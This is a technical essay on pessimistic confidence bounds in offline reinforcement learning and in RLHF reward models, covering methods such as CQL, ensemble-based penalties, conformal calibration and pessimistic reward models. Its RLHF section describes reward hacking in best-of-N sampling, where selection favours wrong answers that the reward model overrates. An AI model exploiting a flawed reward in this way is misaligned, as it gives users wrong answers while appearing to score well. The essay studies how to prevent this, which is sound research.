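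The technician could write a similar instruction to use the rare action for the first 20 jobs and continue only if at least 14 succeed. If the action's true success rate is 0.30, this loses about 8 successes on average over 1,000 jobs. If the rate is 0.90, it loses fewer than 1 on average, while the lower-bound learner loses 200. The instruction is fixed in advance, but it works only if the workshop can see the results and tolerate the failures, which it often can't in the settings where pessimism is most attractive.

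*Bayesian Design Principles for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies Thompson sampling for learners that start with fixed data and can then collect more. Thompson sampling draws a model at random from the learner's beliefs and acts as if it were true. A single performance guarantee covers both the first decision after fixed data and online learning from scratch. Counterexamples show that a learner using the upper bound lacks this guarantee in the first case, and that one using the lower bound lacks it in the second.

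Ni and colleagues extended the Bayesian approach to robots with NEUBAY, which trains 100 models on the data and looks for a policy that does well on average across them, with no penalty for uncertainty. To prevent overestimation, it simulates long runs, often of 64 to 512 steps. The value of a simulated run is the sum of its rewards plus the estimated value of its last state. Overestimation comes mainly from that estimate, which, with γ = 0.99, has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps but only 0.08 after 256.

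The method still uses uncertainty, but only to stop a simulation where the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the data. When Ni and colleagues lowered this threshold to the level of disagreement that 10 percent of the data exceed, simulations became shorter and the average score on the 12 D4RL data sets fell from 80.1 to 22.5. The runs that failed severely overestimated values.

| Tasks | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method compared |
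|---|---|---|
| Walking and running robots, D4RL | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Walking and running robots, NeoRL | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robotic hand | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The comparison for the hand and the maze includes only methods that learn a model. NEUBAY had the highest average score on 7 of the 33 data sets, but the best pessimistic method did better on average in every group. The type of data mattered, as the theory predicts. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 data sets from poor policies and 5 of 7 with moderate quality and coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with moderate quality and narrow coverage. Memory contributed little to the result on the walking and running robots. Without it, the average fell to 75.8 on D4RL but rose to 66.8 on NeoRL.

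### Good behavior from wrong rewards

Pessimism can also help agents behave well when the rewards in the data are wrong, a benefit that the usual guarantees don't cover. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms, often after replacing the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negative of the true rewards. On several data sets for a hopping robot, agents trained with wrong rewards still moved well and stayed upright. Some did better than the policy that produced the data, and a few did better than agents trained with the true rewards.

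The explanation is that a pessimistic learner gives low values to actions that lead outside the data, so it tries to stay within the data over the long run. In the hopping data, recordings end when the robot falls, and the robots that stay up longest also tend to travel furthest. Staying within the data therefore means not falling, whatever the rewards. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately maximizes the recorded reward subject to staying within the data. It can do well if either the rewards are right or every policy that stays within the data is good.

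The effect disappears without such a pattern in the data. All recordings of another simulated robot, the half-cheetah, have the same length, and agents trained on them with wrong rewards in most cases did no better than imitation. Wrong rewards also did more harm when the data came from many different policies, because there were more ways to stay within the data. More varied data can therefore make a learner more dependent on correct rewards. If the data mostly show behavior that the user doesn't want, a pessimistic learner may also reproduce that behavior even with the right rewards.

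These results also complicate the benchmark evidence for pessimism. Li and colleagues found an especially strong link between long recordings and high reward in the hopping data from a mediocre policy, the same type of data on which a penalty nearly doubled NEUBAY's score. Part of that gain may come from how the recordings end, and might not appear in a data set without this feature. Li and colleagues recommend training each method with wrong rewards as a control, to see how much of its score comes from the data alone.

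## How are bounds built when there are too many states to count?

The state of the simulated hopping robot consists of eleven continuous numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, and its action consists of three more. In a million records, almost no combination of these numbers occurs twice, so nearly every count is zero or one. Dividing each number's range into ten intervals wouldn't help, because that gives 100 trillion cells. The learner has to use records of some states to estimate backups in others, and the width of the bound has to reflect how reliable those estimates are. Widths with proven guarantees exist if the backups follow a linear formula. For neural networks, researchers mostly use substitutes that have no comparable proof.

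### Widths from linear features

Suppose that someone describes each state and action by a list of d numbers, its features φ(s,a), and that every backup is a weighted sum of these features. The learner then has to estimate only d weights, however many states there are. Jin and colleagues use ridge regression, which picks the weights θ̂ that make

Σ (rᵢ + V(s′ᵢ) − φᵢᵀθ)² + λ‖θ‖²

as small as possible. The sum runs over the records, and the last term keeps the weights from becoming very large. The estimated backup is φ(s,a)ᵀθ̂, and its width is

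w(s,a) = β √( φ(s,a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s,a) ), where Λ = λI + Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ

and I is the identity matrix. Each record adds the products of its features to Λ. Λ is therefore large in directions that the data cover well, and its inverse is small there.

The width comes from bounding the error of an estimated backup, φᵀ(θ̂ − θ), where θ now stands for the true weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this error is at most the square root above times the distance between θ̂ and θ, measured with Λ. That distance is the same for every state and action, so if it is at most β with probability 1 − δ, all the intervals hold simultaneously with that probability.

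The formula includes counting as the special case where each state-action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. Λ then has n + λ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the width becomes β/√(n + λ), which shrinks with the count in the same way as the Hoeffding width. Jin and colleagues set λ = 1, so an action with no records gets a width of β. The regression also divides by n + λ, so three successes in four tries give an estimate of 0.60 instead of 0.75, and β includes an allowance for this bias towards zero.

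Shared features make the width depend on more than the number of similar records. Suppose the technician can raise the heat, the pressure or both, and each of two features is 0.7 if the technician raises that setting and 0 otherwise. At first, all 400 records raise both. The technician then adds 100 records that raise only the heat:

| Action | Features | Width with the first 400 records | Width with all 500 records |
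|---|---|---|---|
| Raise both | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.050β | 0.050β |
| Raise heat only | (0.7, 0) | 0.496β | 0.098β |
| Raise pressure only | (0, 0.7) | 0.496β | 0.110β |

The first 400 records show the joint effect of heat and pressure but not how much each contributes, so the widths for raising only one of them are about ten times as large. With the extra records, the learner can subtract to find the effect of pressure. The width for raising pressure alone then falls to 0.110β, even though no record contains that action. If the learner kept a separate count for each action, that width would still be β.

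For processes with H steps and K recorded episodes, Jin and colleagues prove that β = c·dH√(log(2dHK/δ)) is large enough, but they don't calculate the constant c. The factor d makes these widths a poor choice for small tables. With 64 states and two actions, one feature per pair gives d = 128, while a Hoeffding width has no such factor. They note that splitting the sample can reduce the factor. The advantage of these widths is that the number of states does not appear in the guarantee. If the data cover the directions that the best policy's path uses, the loss is at most of order d^1.5 × H²/√K, ignoring logarithms.

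### When the linear formula is wrong

The width accounts only for errors in the weights, not in the formula itself. Suppose the true backup is 0.5 for raising only the heat, 0.5 for raising only the pressure and 0.6 for raising both, because raising either one is nearly as effective as raising both. If the records cover only heat alone and both together, the regression gives pressure a weight of 0.1 and so estimates 0.1 for pressure alone. With 40,000 records of each kind, the width for pressure alone is 0.007β, but the estimate is still 0.4 too low.

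A longer process needs a stronger assumption than linear final values. The learner backs up lower-bound tables, which aren't linear in the features because they contain square roots and clipping. Jin and colleagues therefore assume that the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features. The backup of any table is then linear, since it is the reward plus an average of the table's values, weighted by those probabilities.

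Zanette, Wainwright and Brunskill (2021), in *Provable Benefits of Actor-Critic Methods for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, rank this assumption as the strongest of several. The weakest is that the true action values of every policy under consideration are linear. In some processes that satisfy it, beating a random policy takes exponentially many samples. An intermediate assumption is that backing up a linear function, for any of these policies, gives another nearly linear function.

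This middle assumption is enough for the learner that Zanette and colleagues propose. The learner shifts the estimated weights, within limits set by Λ, to make the policy's value at the starting state as low as possible. It does this rather than subtract a width from each backup, which would make the table nonlinear. This gives a lower bound on the starting state's value, but not on each backup, and standard convex optimization can compute it.

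The difficulty also arises with nonlinear formulas. In ordinary prediction problems, it is generally enough for the family of candidate functions to contain the right one, but Jiang and Xie point out that this is often not enough in reinforcement learning. Each round of regression fits a function to the backup of the current one, so many methods require the family to contain the backup of each of its members, a condition called Bellman completeness. Enlarging the family can break this condition, because the family must then contain the new functions' backups too.

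### What carries over to neural networks

The linear proof needs features fixed beforehand, but a neural network's features change as it trains and depend on the same records that the learner uses for the backups. The proof also needs the exact solution of the regression, and training a network gives only an approximate one.

There are proofs for more general families of functions. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) constructs a set of value functions that contains the best one with high probability. For a family of |G| functions, H steps and n records, the allowance for sampling error in the average squared miss is

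2H² log(|G|/δ) / n

The allowance depends on the number of functions instead of the number of states, and a network with 200,000 weights of 32 bits each can represent up to 2 to the power of 6.4 million functions. With H = 10 and a million records, the allowance is about 890, which rules nothing out because no squared error can exceed 100. Counting every setting of the weights is crude, and finer measures of a network's complexity can give smaller allowances. But even a small allowance limits only the average squared error over the records. An action that appears in one record out of ten thousand hardly affects that average, however wrong its value is.

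In 2020, Buckman and colleagues knew of no useful confidence width for a neural network, but they expected better uncertainty estimates to replace methods that simply stay close to the data. Researchers have since found estimates that are useful for choosing actions, but proofs remain limited. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, noted that provably correct estimates still required very simple environments, typically small tables or linear processes. Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, combines neural networks with a statistical method that has a proof, but says the result is not a guarantee for each state.

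### The lowest of many networks

If several networks train on the same data from different random starting weights, they tend to agree where there are many records and disagree elsewhere. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, use this disagreement as a substitute for the width. Their method, SAC-N, modifies soft actor-critic as follows:

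1. It trains N networks to estimate action values, all on the same records.
2. For each record, it lets the current policy pick an action in the next state and takes the lowest of the N estimates for that action. The reward plus γ times this lowest estimate is the target for every network.
3. It adjusts the policy towards actions whose lowest estimate is high, and then repeats the process.

An and colleagues explain the method as a kind of lower bound. If the N estimates were independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the lowest would average about m − kσ. By their formula, k is 0.60 for two networks, 1.56 for ten, 2.25 for fifty and 3.03 for five hundred. Each added network makes the learner more pessimistic, but by less than the one before.

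The spread σ measures how much the networks differ from each other, not how far they are from the truth. Suppose five hundred networks train on the technician's four tries of the rare action, three of which succeeded. Each network can fit the average of 0.75 exactly, so the lowest estimate is also 0.75, even though the Hoeffding width for the same four tries is 0.74. The networks all share the same sampling error, and their disagreement mostly reflects their random starting weights, which matter where there are no records to fit. The lowest estimate is therefore not, in general, a lower bound on either the backup or the long-run value. It would be one only if the spread were large enough to cover the networks' shared errors.

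The spread can still help a learner avoid unfamiliar actions. On data from a simulated running robot, An and colleagues found that throughout training the penalty was much larger for random actions than for recorded ones, and that the gap grew with the number of networks.

SAC-N needed 500 networks on one data set for the hopping robot. An and colleagues traced this to networks whose estimates rise and fall together as the action changes. Such networks give similar estimates even for actions outside the data, so the penalty there is too small. The researchers added a training term that makes the networks' slopes differ more, and the new method, EDAC, needed fewer than 50 networks on the hopping tasks. But the designer chooses the strength of this term, which makes it harder still to interpret the spread as a confidence width.

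An and colleagues tested SAC-N and EDAC on 18 D4RL data sets for walking and running robots. On average, EDAC scored 85.2 and SAC-N 84.5, compared with 73.7 for conservative Q-learning and 16.2 for ordinary soft actor-critic. On a data set of only 5,000 steps, in which people demonstrated how to turn a pen with a robotic hand, SAC-N scored 9.5, while imitation scored 25.8 and EDAC 52.1.

### Why the networks should not share a target

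SAC-N gives all its networks the same pessimistic target. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that this practice can turn a penalty into a bonus.

Lowering the targets for some records may raise the estimates for other actions. For example, a straight line with height y₁ at position 1 and y₂ at position 2 has height 2y₂ − y₁ at position 3. If the networks disagree strongly at position 1 and less at position 2, the learner might lower y₁ by 3 and y₂ by 1, which raises the prediction at position 3 by 1. A network that extrapolates can behave in the same way. If the rise is larger than the penalty subtracted at position 3, the supposed lower bound ends up above the estimate computed without any penalties.

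Ghasemipour and colleagues derived this for extremely wide networks, whose training follows a known formula. They also simulated small linear learners on random data 1,000 times and discarded the runs in which the backups might diverge. In 221 of the remaining runs, the penalty became a bonus for at least one state and action.

In MSG, each network in the ensemble backs up its own estimate of the next state's value. Only the policy uses the combined value, which is the networks' average minus a multiple of their standard deviation. Each network's errors therefore pass through all the backups before the learner measures the spread. Because a standard deviation is never negative, the combined value is never higher than the networks' average. But it is still above the true value if the average is too high by more than the amount subtracted.

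The multiples used in the experiments show that the spread is far from an ordinary standard error. If errors were normal and the spread measured them correctly, subtracting two standard deviations would give a lower bound that holds about 98 percent of the time. Ghasemipour and colleagues subtract four or eight, choosing the multiple for each task by how well the policy performed.

The difference between shared and separate targets mattered most in mazes, where a four-legged robot has to reach a far corner. The data contain runs along many different paths, and the learner has to combine parts of them. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. These are the scores in the four larger mazes, with implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns only from recorded actions, for comparison:

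| Data set | Conservative Q-learning | IQL | MSG, 4 networks | MSG, 64 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, chosen goals | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium maze, random goals | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large maze, chosen goals | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large maze, random goals | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

The same program failed completely in these mazes when it used shared targets, a change of only two lines of code. With four networks, sharing the lowest estimate worked as well as MSG on the walking and running robots, but with 64 networks its performance fell sharply on 7 of 12 data sets. This drop is hard to reconcile with An and colleagues' good results from large numbers of networks. The two groups used different programs and settings, so the number of networks is probably not the only cause.

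Separate networks also take a lot of computation. Training with 64 of them ran at about a ninth of the speed of a single network. Versions in which the networks share most of their layers need less computation, but they were unreliable in the mazes and failed with most settings.

### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) doesn't estimate uncertainty at all. While the network learns to match the estimated backups, an extra term in its training lowers the values of actions that the current policy favors and raises those of recorded actions:

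ordinary error + α × (average value of the policy's actions − average value of recorded actions)

A table with one state shows what this does. Let μ(a) be the probability that the policy picks action a, and d(a) the action's share of the records. If the ordinary error is half the average squared error, the values that minimize the total are

Q(a) = estimated backup − α ( μ(a)/d(a) − 1 )

The technician's rare action makes up 4 of 404 records, or about 1 percent. If the policy always picks the rare action, the penalty on it is 100α. With α = 0.01, the rare action's value falls from 0.75 to −0.25, and the routine action's rises from 0.70 to 0.71. The policy then moves towards the routine action, which reduces the penalty on the rare one. The two values are equal, at about 0.70, when the policy picks the rare action about 6 percent of the time.

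The penalty depends on an action's share of the records, not on how many records it has. With a hundred times as many records of both actions, the Hoeffding width for the rare action would fall from 0.74 to 0.074, but the penalty would stay the same. For this reason, Buckman and colleagues group CQL with the methods that penalize any departure from the data.

CQL can give a lower bound on the policy's value, but not on each backup, because it raises the values of actions that are more common in the data than under the policy. Upadhyay describes its values as proven lower bounds for every state and action in the data, but this can't be true of the version with both terms. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the penalty is α(Σ μ²/d − 1), which is never negative. If α is large enough for the penalty to outweigh the sampling error, the estimated value of the policy is a lower bound on its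 true value.

In the example, α = 0.01 is too small. If the true success rates are 0.70 and 0.30, the mixed policy earns 0.68, less than its estimated value of 0.70. The penalty lowers the estimate by only 0.002, while the four lucky tries raise it by 0.027. Choosing α correctly requires knowing how large the sampling error can be, which is what a confidence interval provides.

### Conformal calibration

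Conformal prediction turns the errors of any predictor into an interval with a known failure probability. It works for neural networks because it makes no assumptions about how the predictor works. The learner sets some records aside and measures the trained network's error on each. In UNIQ, the error is the difference between the value of a state and the reward plus γ times the value of the next state.

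Suppose there are 999 held-out records, and let q̂ be the 900th smallest miss. A new record from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible places in the ranking, so its miss is at most q̂ with probability at least 90 percent.

This statement is valid, but it doesn't bound the backup. The miss on one record includes the randomness of the outcome, so q̂ doesn't shrink to zero as the data grow, whereas the width of a confidence interval around an average does. The 90 percent is also an average over all records. The rare action makes up only 1 percent of the technician's data, so the statement could be true even if the miss exceeded q̂ on every record of that action. A new policy may also visit states that aren't in the data, and its records would then no longer come from the same source.

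UNIQ uses q̂ only to set a scale. It trains several networks and calculates

u(s) = disagreement between the networks at s / q̂

UNIQ builds on IQL, which gives each state a value between the average value of its recorded actions and the value of the best one. The expectile level sets where in this range the value falls. A level of 0.5 gives the average, and higher levels give values closer to the best. UNIQ lowers the level in states where its networks disagree, which makes its estimates more cautious there. With its usual settings, the level is about 0.9 where the networks agree almost perfectly, 0.7 where u = 1 and 0.5 where u = 2. For most tasks, UNIQ also subtracts half the disagreement from the value of the next state.

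Upadhyay argues that u should exceed 1 in at most 10 percent of the states that the data cover. But the 90 percent guarantee applies to misses on records, not to disagreement between networks. The argument works only if misses and disagreement are large in the same states, which nobody has proved. UNIQ therefore does not bound the backup or the long-run value.

It's also unclear how much the calibration contributes. In one run on a hopping data set, the full method scored 59.3 and a version without calibration scored 16.1, which Upadhyay takes as evidence that calibration is critical. But on this data set the full method subtracted none of the disagreement from the next state's value, while the other version subtracted all of it. When both subtracted the same amount, the calibrated version scored 13.7 and the uncalibrated one 16.1. Averaged over four data sets, the calibrated version scored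 higher, 48.0 to 45.2.

### Better scores and valid bounds

Upadhyay compares UNIQ with published results on nine D4RL data sets, three for each of three simulated robots. The data for each robot come from a mediocre policy, from the training of such a policy, or from a mixture of mediocre and expert policies. Researchers train each method on the fixed data, then run its policy in the simulator, where an expert scores about 100.

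| Method | How it avoids unfamiliar actions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Copies the recorded actions | 50.4 |
| CQL | Lowers the values of the policy's actions relative to recorded ones | 78.3 |
| IQL | Learns values only from recorded actions | 81.6 |
| SAC-N | Uses the lowest of many networks | 83.5 |
| UNIQ | Adjusts IQL by calibrated disagreement | 85.2 |
| ReBRAC | Penalizes departures from recorded actions | 89.7 |
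| EDAC | Uses the lowest of many diversified networks | 92.9 |

Buckman and colleagues' forecast looks half right in this comparison. The best method relies on an estimate of uncertainty, but the second best, which only stays close to the data, isn't obsolete. The ranking also depends on which SAC-N score is used for one hopping data set. The table uses 40.8, from a later reproduction, whereas An and colleagues had reported 100.3. With their figure, SAC-N's average would be 90.1, ahead of both UNIQ and ReBRAC.

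Even a reliable ranking wouldn't show whether the bounds hold, because a policy's score depends only on the actions it picks. Shifting all the final values by the same amount can make the bounds valid or invalid without changing those actions.

A more direct test compares the learner's values with the rewards its policy then earns. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran this test in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* on a method that uses two networks. Their lower bound is the average of the two networks' estimates minus half the difference between them, which equals the smaller estimate. Before each backup, the learner moves the policy's action slightly in the direction that raises this bound, then uses the adjusted action for both the backup and training the policy.

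Zhang and colleagues added this step to TD3+BC, a method that combines value learning with imitation. They ran the resulting policies from 1,000 random states and measured the average gap between estimated and actual discounted reward:

| Data set | TD3+BC | CQL | TD3+BC with the new step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot, mediocre policy | 132.9 | 36.2 | 17.5 |
| Running robot, mediocre and expert policies | 341.4 | 32.8 | 16.4 |
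| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 110.1 | 86.1 | 79.4 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 110.9 | 65.8 | 64.3 |

The new step made the estimates much more accurate for the running robot, but in the mazes they were only slightly better than CQL's. Zhang and colleagues also tested the step on NeoRL-2, a benchmark that simulates practical difficulties such as delays and outside disturbances. Its seven tasks include controlling a pipeline, a patient's blood sugar and a fusion reactor. The average score rose from 64.1 to 66.5.

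These gaps measure the size of the errors, not how often a bound fails. An average gap of 17.5 could come from values that are all slightly too high, in which case the lower bound never holds, or from a few large errors among many valid bounds. CQL's predictions for the hopping robot were too low on average, but that average doesn't show how often a prediction was too high.

To test a lower bound, one would fix a failure probability in advance, calculate the bound for many starting states, run the policy repeatedly from each, and count how often the average reward falls below the bound. Repeating this with newly collected data sets would show whether the bound fails no more often than the chosen probability. A simulator makes such a test possible, though the result would apply only to processes like the simulated one.

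## Do the bounds help when the reward is learned from human feedback?

In the examples so far, each record contained a reward, such as a purchase or a finished job. Nobody can measure the quality of a summary or a piece of advice so directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers instead ask people which of two answers they prefer, fit a reward to these choices, and train a language model to earn a high reward.

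Most analyses treat the prompt as the state and the whole answer as a single action. The process ends with the answer, so the Bellman backup has no next state and equals the reward. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that the transitions would be certain even if each word counted as an action, because the next state is the text so far plus the new word. All the uncertainty is therefore in the reward.

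### From comparisons to rewards

The usual way to fit the reward is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a reward r, and that a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

If the rewards are equal, each answer wins half the time. A difference of 1 gives the better answer a 73 percent chance of winning, and a difference of 2 gives it 88 percent.

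The learner chooses the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If answer a wins k of n comparisons with answer b, the fitted difference in their rewards is ln(k/(n − k)). For example, 280 wins in 400 comparisons give a difference of 0.85, and 3 wins in 4 give 1.10. If a wins every time, the fitted difference is infinite, so the learner has to limit how large rewards can be.

The formula depends only on differences in reward. Adding 5 to the rewards of both answers doesn't change any probability, so comparing the two answers can't show whether both are good or both are bad.

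People can compare only a tiny share of all possible answers, so developers train a neural network, the reward model, to score any answer to any prompt.

### Searching for a high score

The optimizer's curse applies here too, because training favors the answers with the highest scores. This is easiest to see in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes N answers and the reward model's scores determine which one is used. Suppose that 70 percent of the answers are correct, 29 percent are wrong in ordinary ways and receive low scores, and the remaining 1 percent are wrong but written in a style that receives the highest scores.

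| Answers sampled | Chance that the chosen answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 4 | 95% |
| 64 | 53% |
| 512 | 0.6% |

A few samples help because one of them is probably correct. With hundreds of samples, at least one answer that the reward model overrates will almost certainly appear and be selected. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking as the pattern where, beyond some threshold, the true reward falls while the model's score keeps rising. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-N sampling suffers from reward hacking when N is large.

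A common safeguard in training is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Like the proximal penalty in Buckman and colleagues' experiments, it discourages all departures from familiar behavior, even those that many comparisons support.

### The width of a learned reward

A confidence width can separate well-supported departures from poorly supported ones. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) derives one for rewards that are a weighted sum θᵀφ of d fixed features. Each comparison gives a difference x between the features of its two answers. The matrix built from these differences, Λ = λI + Σ xxᵀ, has the same form as the one for linear backups.

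The proof limits how far the fitted weights θ̂ can be from the true weights θ:

- At the true weights, each comparison pulls the fit in the direction x, in proportion to its outcome (1 or 0) minus the probability of a win. These errors average zero and partly cancel. With probability 1 − δ, the total pull, measured with Λ⁻¹, is at most of order √(d + ln(1/δ)).
- Moving away from the true weights also makes the data less probable, by an amount that grows with the square of the distance. The strength of this effect is at least γ = 1/(2 + e^D + e^(−D)), where D is the largest possible difference in reward between two compared answers.
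- The fit moves only as far as the pull outweighs this loss. The distance between θ̂ and θ, measured with Λ, is therefore at most some β of order √(d + ln(1/δ))/γ, plus a small allowance for λ.

As with linear backups, this limits the error of the estimates. The estimated difference in reward between answer a and a reference answer is off by at most

w(a) = β √( zᵀ Λ⁻¹ z ), where z = φ(a) − φ(reference)

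A large D can make the width large. Raising D from 2 to 6 makes γ about 40 times smaller and the width about 40 times larger. If one answer wins almost every comparison, we can tell from the results that it is better, but not by how much.

The reference answer matters because comparisons determine only differences in reward. Suppose two answers have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), and raters have compared them 100 times. Every comparison has the feature difference x = (0, 1), so the data contain no information about the first feature. With λ = 1, the first answer's reward has a width of 1.00β by itself, but only 0.10β relative to the second answer's reward. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

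Some developers ask raters to rank several answers at once and then split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of seven answers gives 21 pairs, but they all come from one person's judgment. In Zhu and colleagues' bound for this method, n is therefore the number of rankings, not pairs.

### An answer nobody compared

Zhu and colleagues also construct a case in which the point-estimate learner keeps failing however many comparisons it has. There are four possible answers. The first feature has a true weight of −1 and the second a true weight of 0.1:

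| Answer | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | n − 1 with answer 2 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 | n − 1 with answer 1, one with answer 3 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | One with answer 2 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | None |

Answer 2 is worse than answer 3 by 1, but it wins their single comparison with probability 0.27. When it does, the fitted weight of the first feature is positive in any large data set, so the learner picks answer 1 or 2 and loses at least 1. More comparisons of answers 1 and 2 don't help, because those two answers share the first feature. The average loss therefore stays near 0.27. Zhu and colleagues prove that it is at least 0.1 for any n above 500.

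The lower-bound learner can find answer 4, although no rater saw it. Answers 4 and 3 differ by the second feature, as do answers 1 and 2. With 1,000 comparisons of answers 1 and 2, answer 4 has a width of about 0.03β relative to answer 3, while answers 1 and 2 have widths of about β. The lower-bound learner's loss is at most of order ln(1/δ)/√n.

The coverage condition is therefore about differences in features. The comparisons must cover the direction from the reference to the best policy's answers, averaged over prompts, but they don't have to include those answers. Zhu and colleagues show that, for a given level of coverage, no method can improve on the pessimistic one by more than a constant factor.

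### Pessimism in training

This width, like the one for linear backups, doesn't carry over directly to neural networks. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) build the pessimism into the reward model. They first fit it to the comparisons as usual. Then they repeatedly sample 64 answers per prompt, pick the one with the highest score, and lower its score relative to that of an ordinary answer. The reward model must still predict the raters' choices well, which limits how far scores can fall.

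They tested this on summaries of online posts, using Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. The policies learned through proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm. A larger language model then judged how often each policy's summary was better than one written by a person:

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
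| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the KL penalty, the ordinary reward led to a useless policy, while the pessimistic reward gave the best result in the table. The pessimistic policy had moved about ten times as far from the starting model as the penalized ones, so a large departure isn't harmful in itself. But it scored only 0.6 points above the ordinary method with the penalty, so in these tests pessimism could replace the penalty but hardly improved on it. The difference was larger in a second task, writing positive film reviews, where the pessimistic method scored 98.3 and the ordinary method 91.8.

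Other developers train several reward models and combine their scores. Hahami and colleagues derive a general rule for this:

pessimistic reward = −c ln( average of e^(−r/c) )

The average is over the models' scores r. As c increases, the result rises from near the lowest score toward the mean, so a smaller c means more caution. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance σ², the result is m − σ²/(2c).

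This shortcut can be inaccurate when the models split into two groups. Suppose eight of ten models give an answer a score of 1 and two give it −1. With c = 1, the full rule gives 0.18 and the shortcut gives 0.24. With c = 0.1, the full rule gives −0.84, but the shortcut gives −2.96, far below the lowest score from any model. Variance estimates from small ensembles are also poor, with a typical error of 71 percent for five models. Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments, and their rule does not specify a failure probability. Like the ensembles in the last section, the rule can only reflect disagreement between the models.

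### Pessimism in choosing among samples

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) applied a penalty to best-of-N sampling. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and subtracted its prediction error from each answer's score. The error tends to be large for unusual answers. Online learners have used similar errors as a bonus for exploration, so this penalty is again an optimistic method with the sign reversed.

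The language model was Llama-3.2-3B, with up to 512 samples per question. The second network saw only answers to questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each entry shows the best accuracy at any number of samples, followed by the accuracy at 512:

| Questions | Score only | Score minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
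| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard, mixed reasoning | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. But on the two harder sets, the learner did better when it ignored the reward model and chose the most typical answer. Choosing the most typical answer resembles imitation, which also does well when the rewards are unreliable.

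In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first among 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer also lacked the required format for the final number, so part of the gain may come from favoring properly formatted answers. The penalty measures how unusual an answer is, not how many human comparisons support its score, so it isn't a confidence width.

Huang and colleagues use rejection sampling to limit how far the chosen answers depart from the language model's usual ones, and they prove that their method's performance doesn't decline as N grows. Yu and colleagues consider it too cautious in practice, since it treats all unusual answers alike. The best method also depends on the goal. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) compares methods by how often their answers win a comparison, instead of by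 average reward. It proves that earlier approaches are suboptimal by this measure, and that a simple variant of best-of-N is optimal and avoids reward hacking.

### Optimism in choosing comparisons

If developers can still ask raters for more comparisons, the learner is online again, and upper bounds become useful. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses them to decide which two answers to compare. For each prompt, 30 language models each write an answer. The paper's DeltaUCB method then picks the pair with the largest possible gap in reward, which is the upper bound for one answer minus the lower bound for the other.

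Suppose three answers have estimated rewards of 2.0 ± 0.2, 1.0 ± 1.5 and 0.0 ± 0.3. DeltaUCB compares the second and third because the second could be as high as 2.5 and the third as low as −0.3, a gap of 2.8. The first and third have the largest gap between estimates, but within these bounds their rewards could differ by at most 2.5. Melikidze and colleagues look for large gaps because earlier work found that the difference between two answers matters more for training than how good they are. With as little as a sixth of the labeled data, their two new methods, DeltaUCB and one based on random draws, matched or beat fixed ways of choosing pairs.

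However, optimism can fail when the feedback is comparisons. With an ordinary reward, trying an action narrows the interval for its reward, so an upper bound that is too high comes down. Comparing two answers narrows only the interval for the difference between their rewards, which may not be the interval that made the learner optimistic.

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example with three answers, one worth 1 and two worth 0. In the simplest version, the learner measures rewards relative to the good answer. The two bad answers look promising because the learner is uncertain how their rewards differ from the good one's. It therefore samples both answers for its next comparison from these two, and learns only how they compare with each other.

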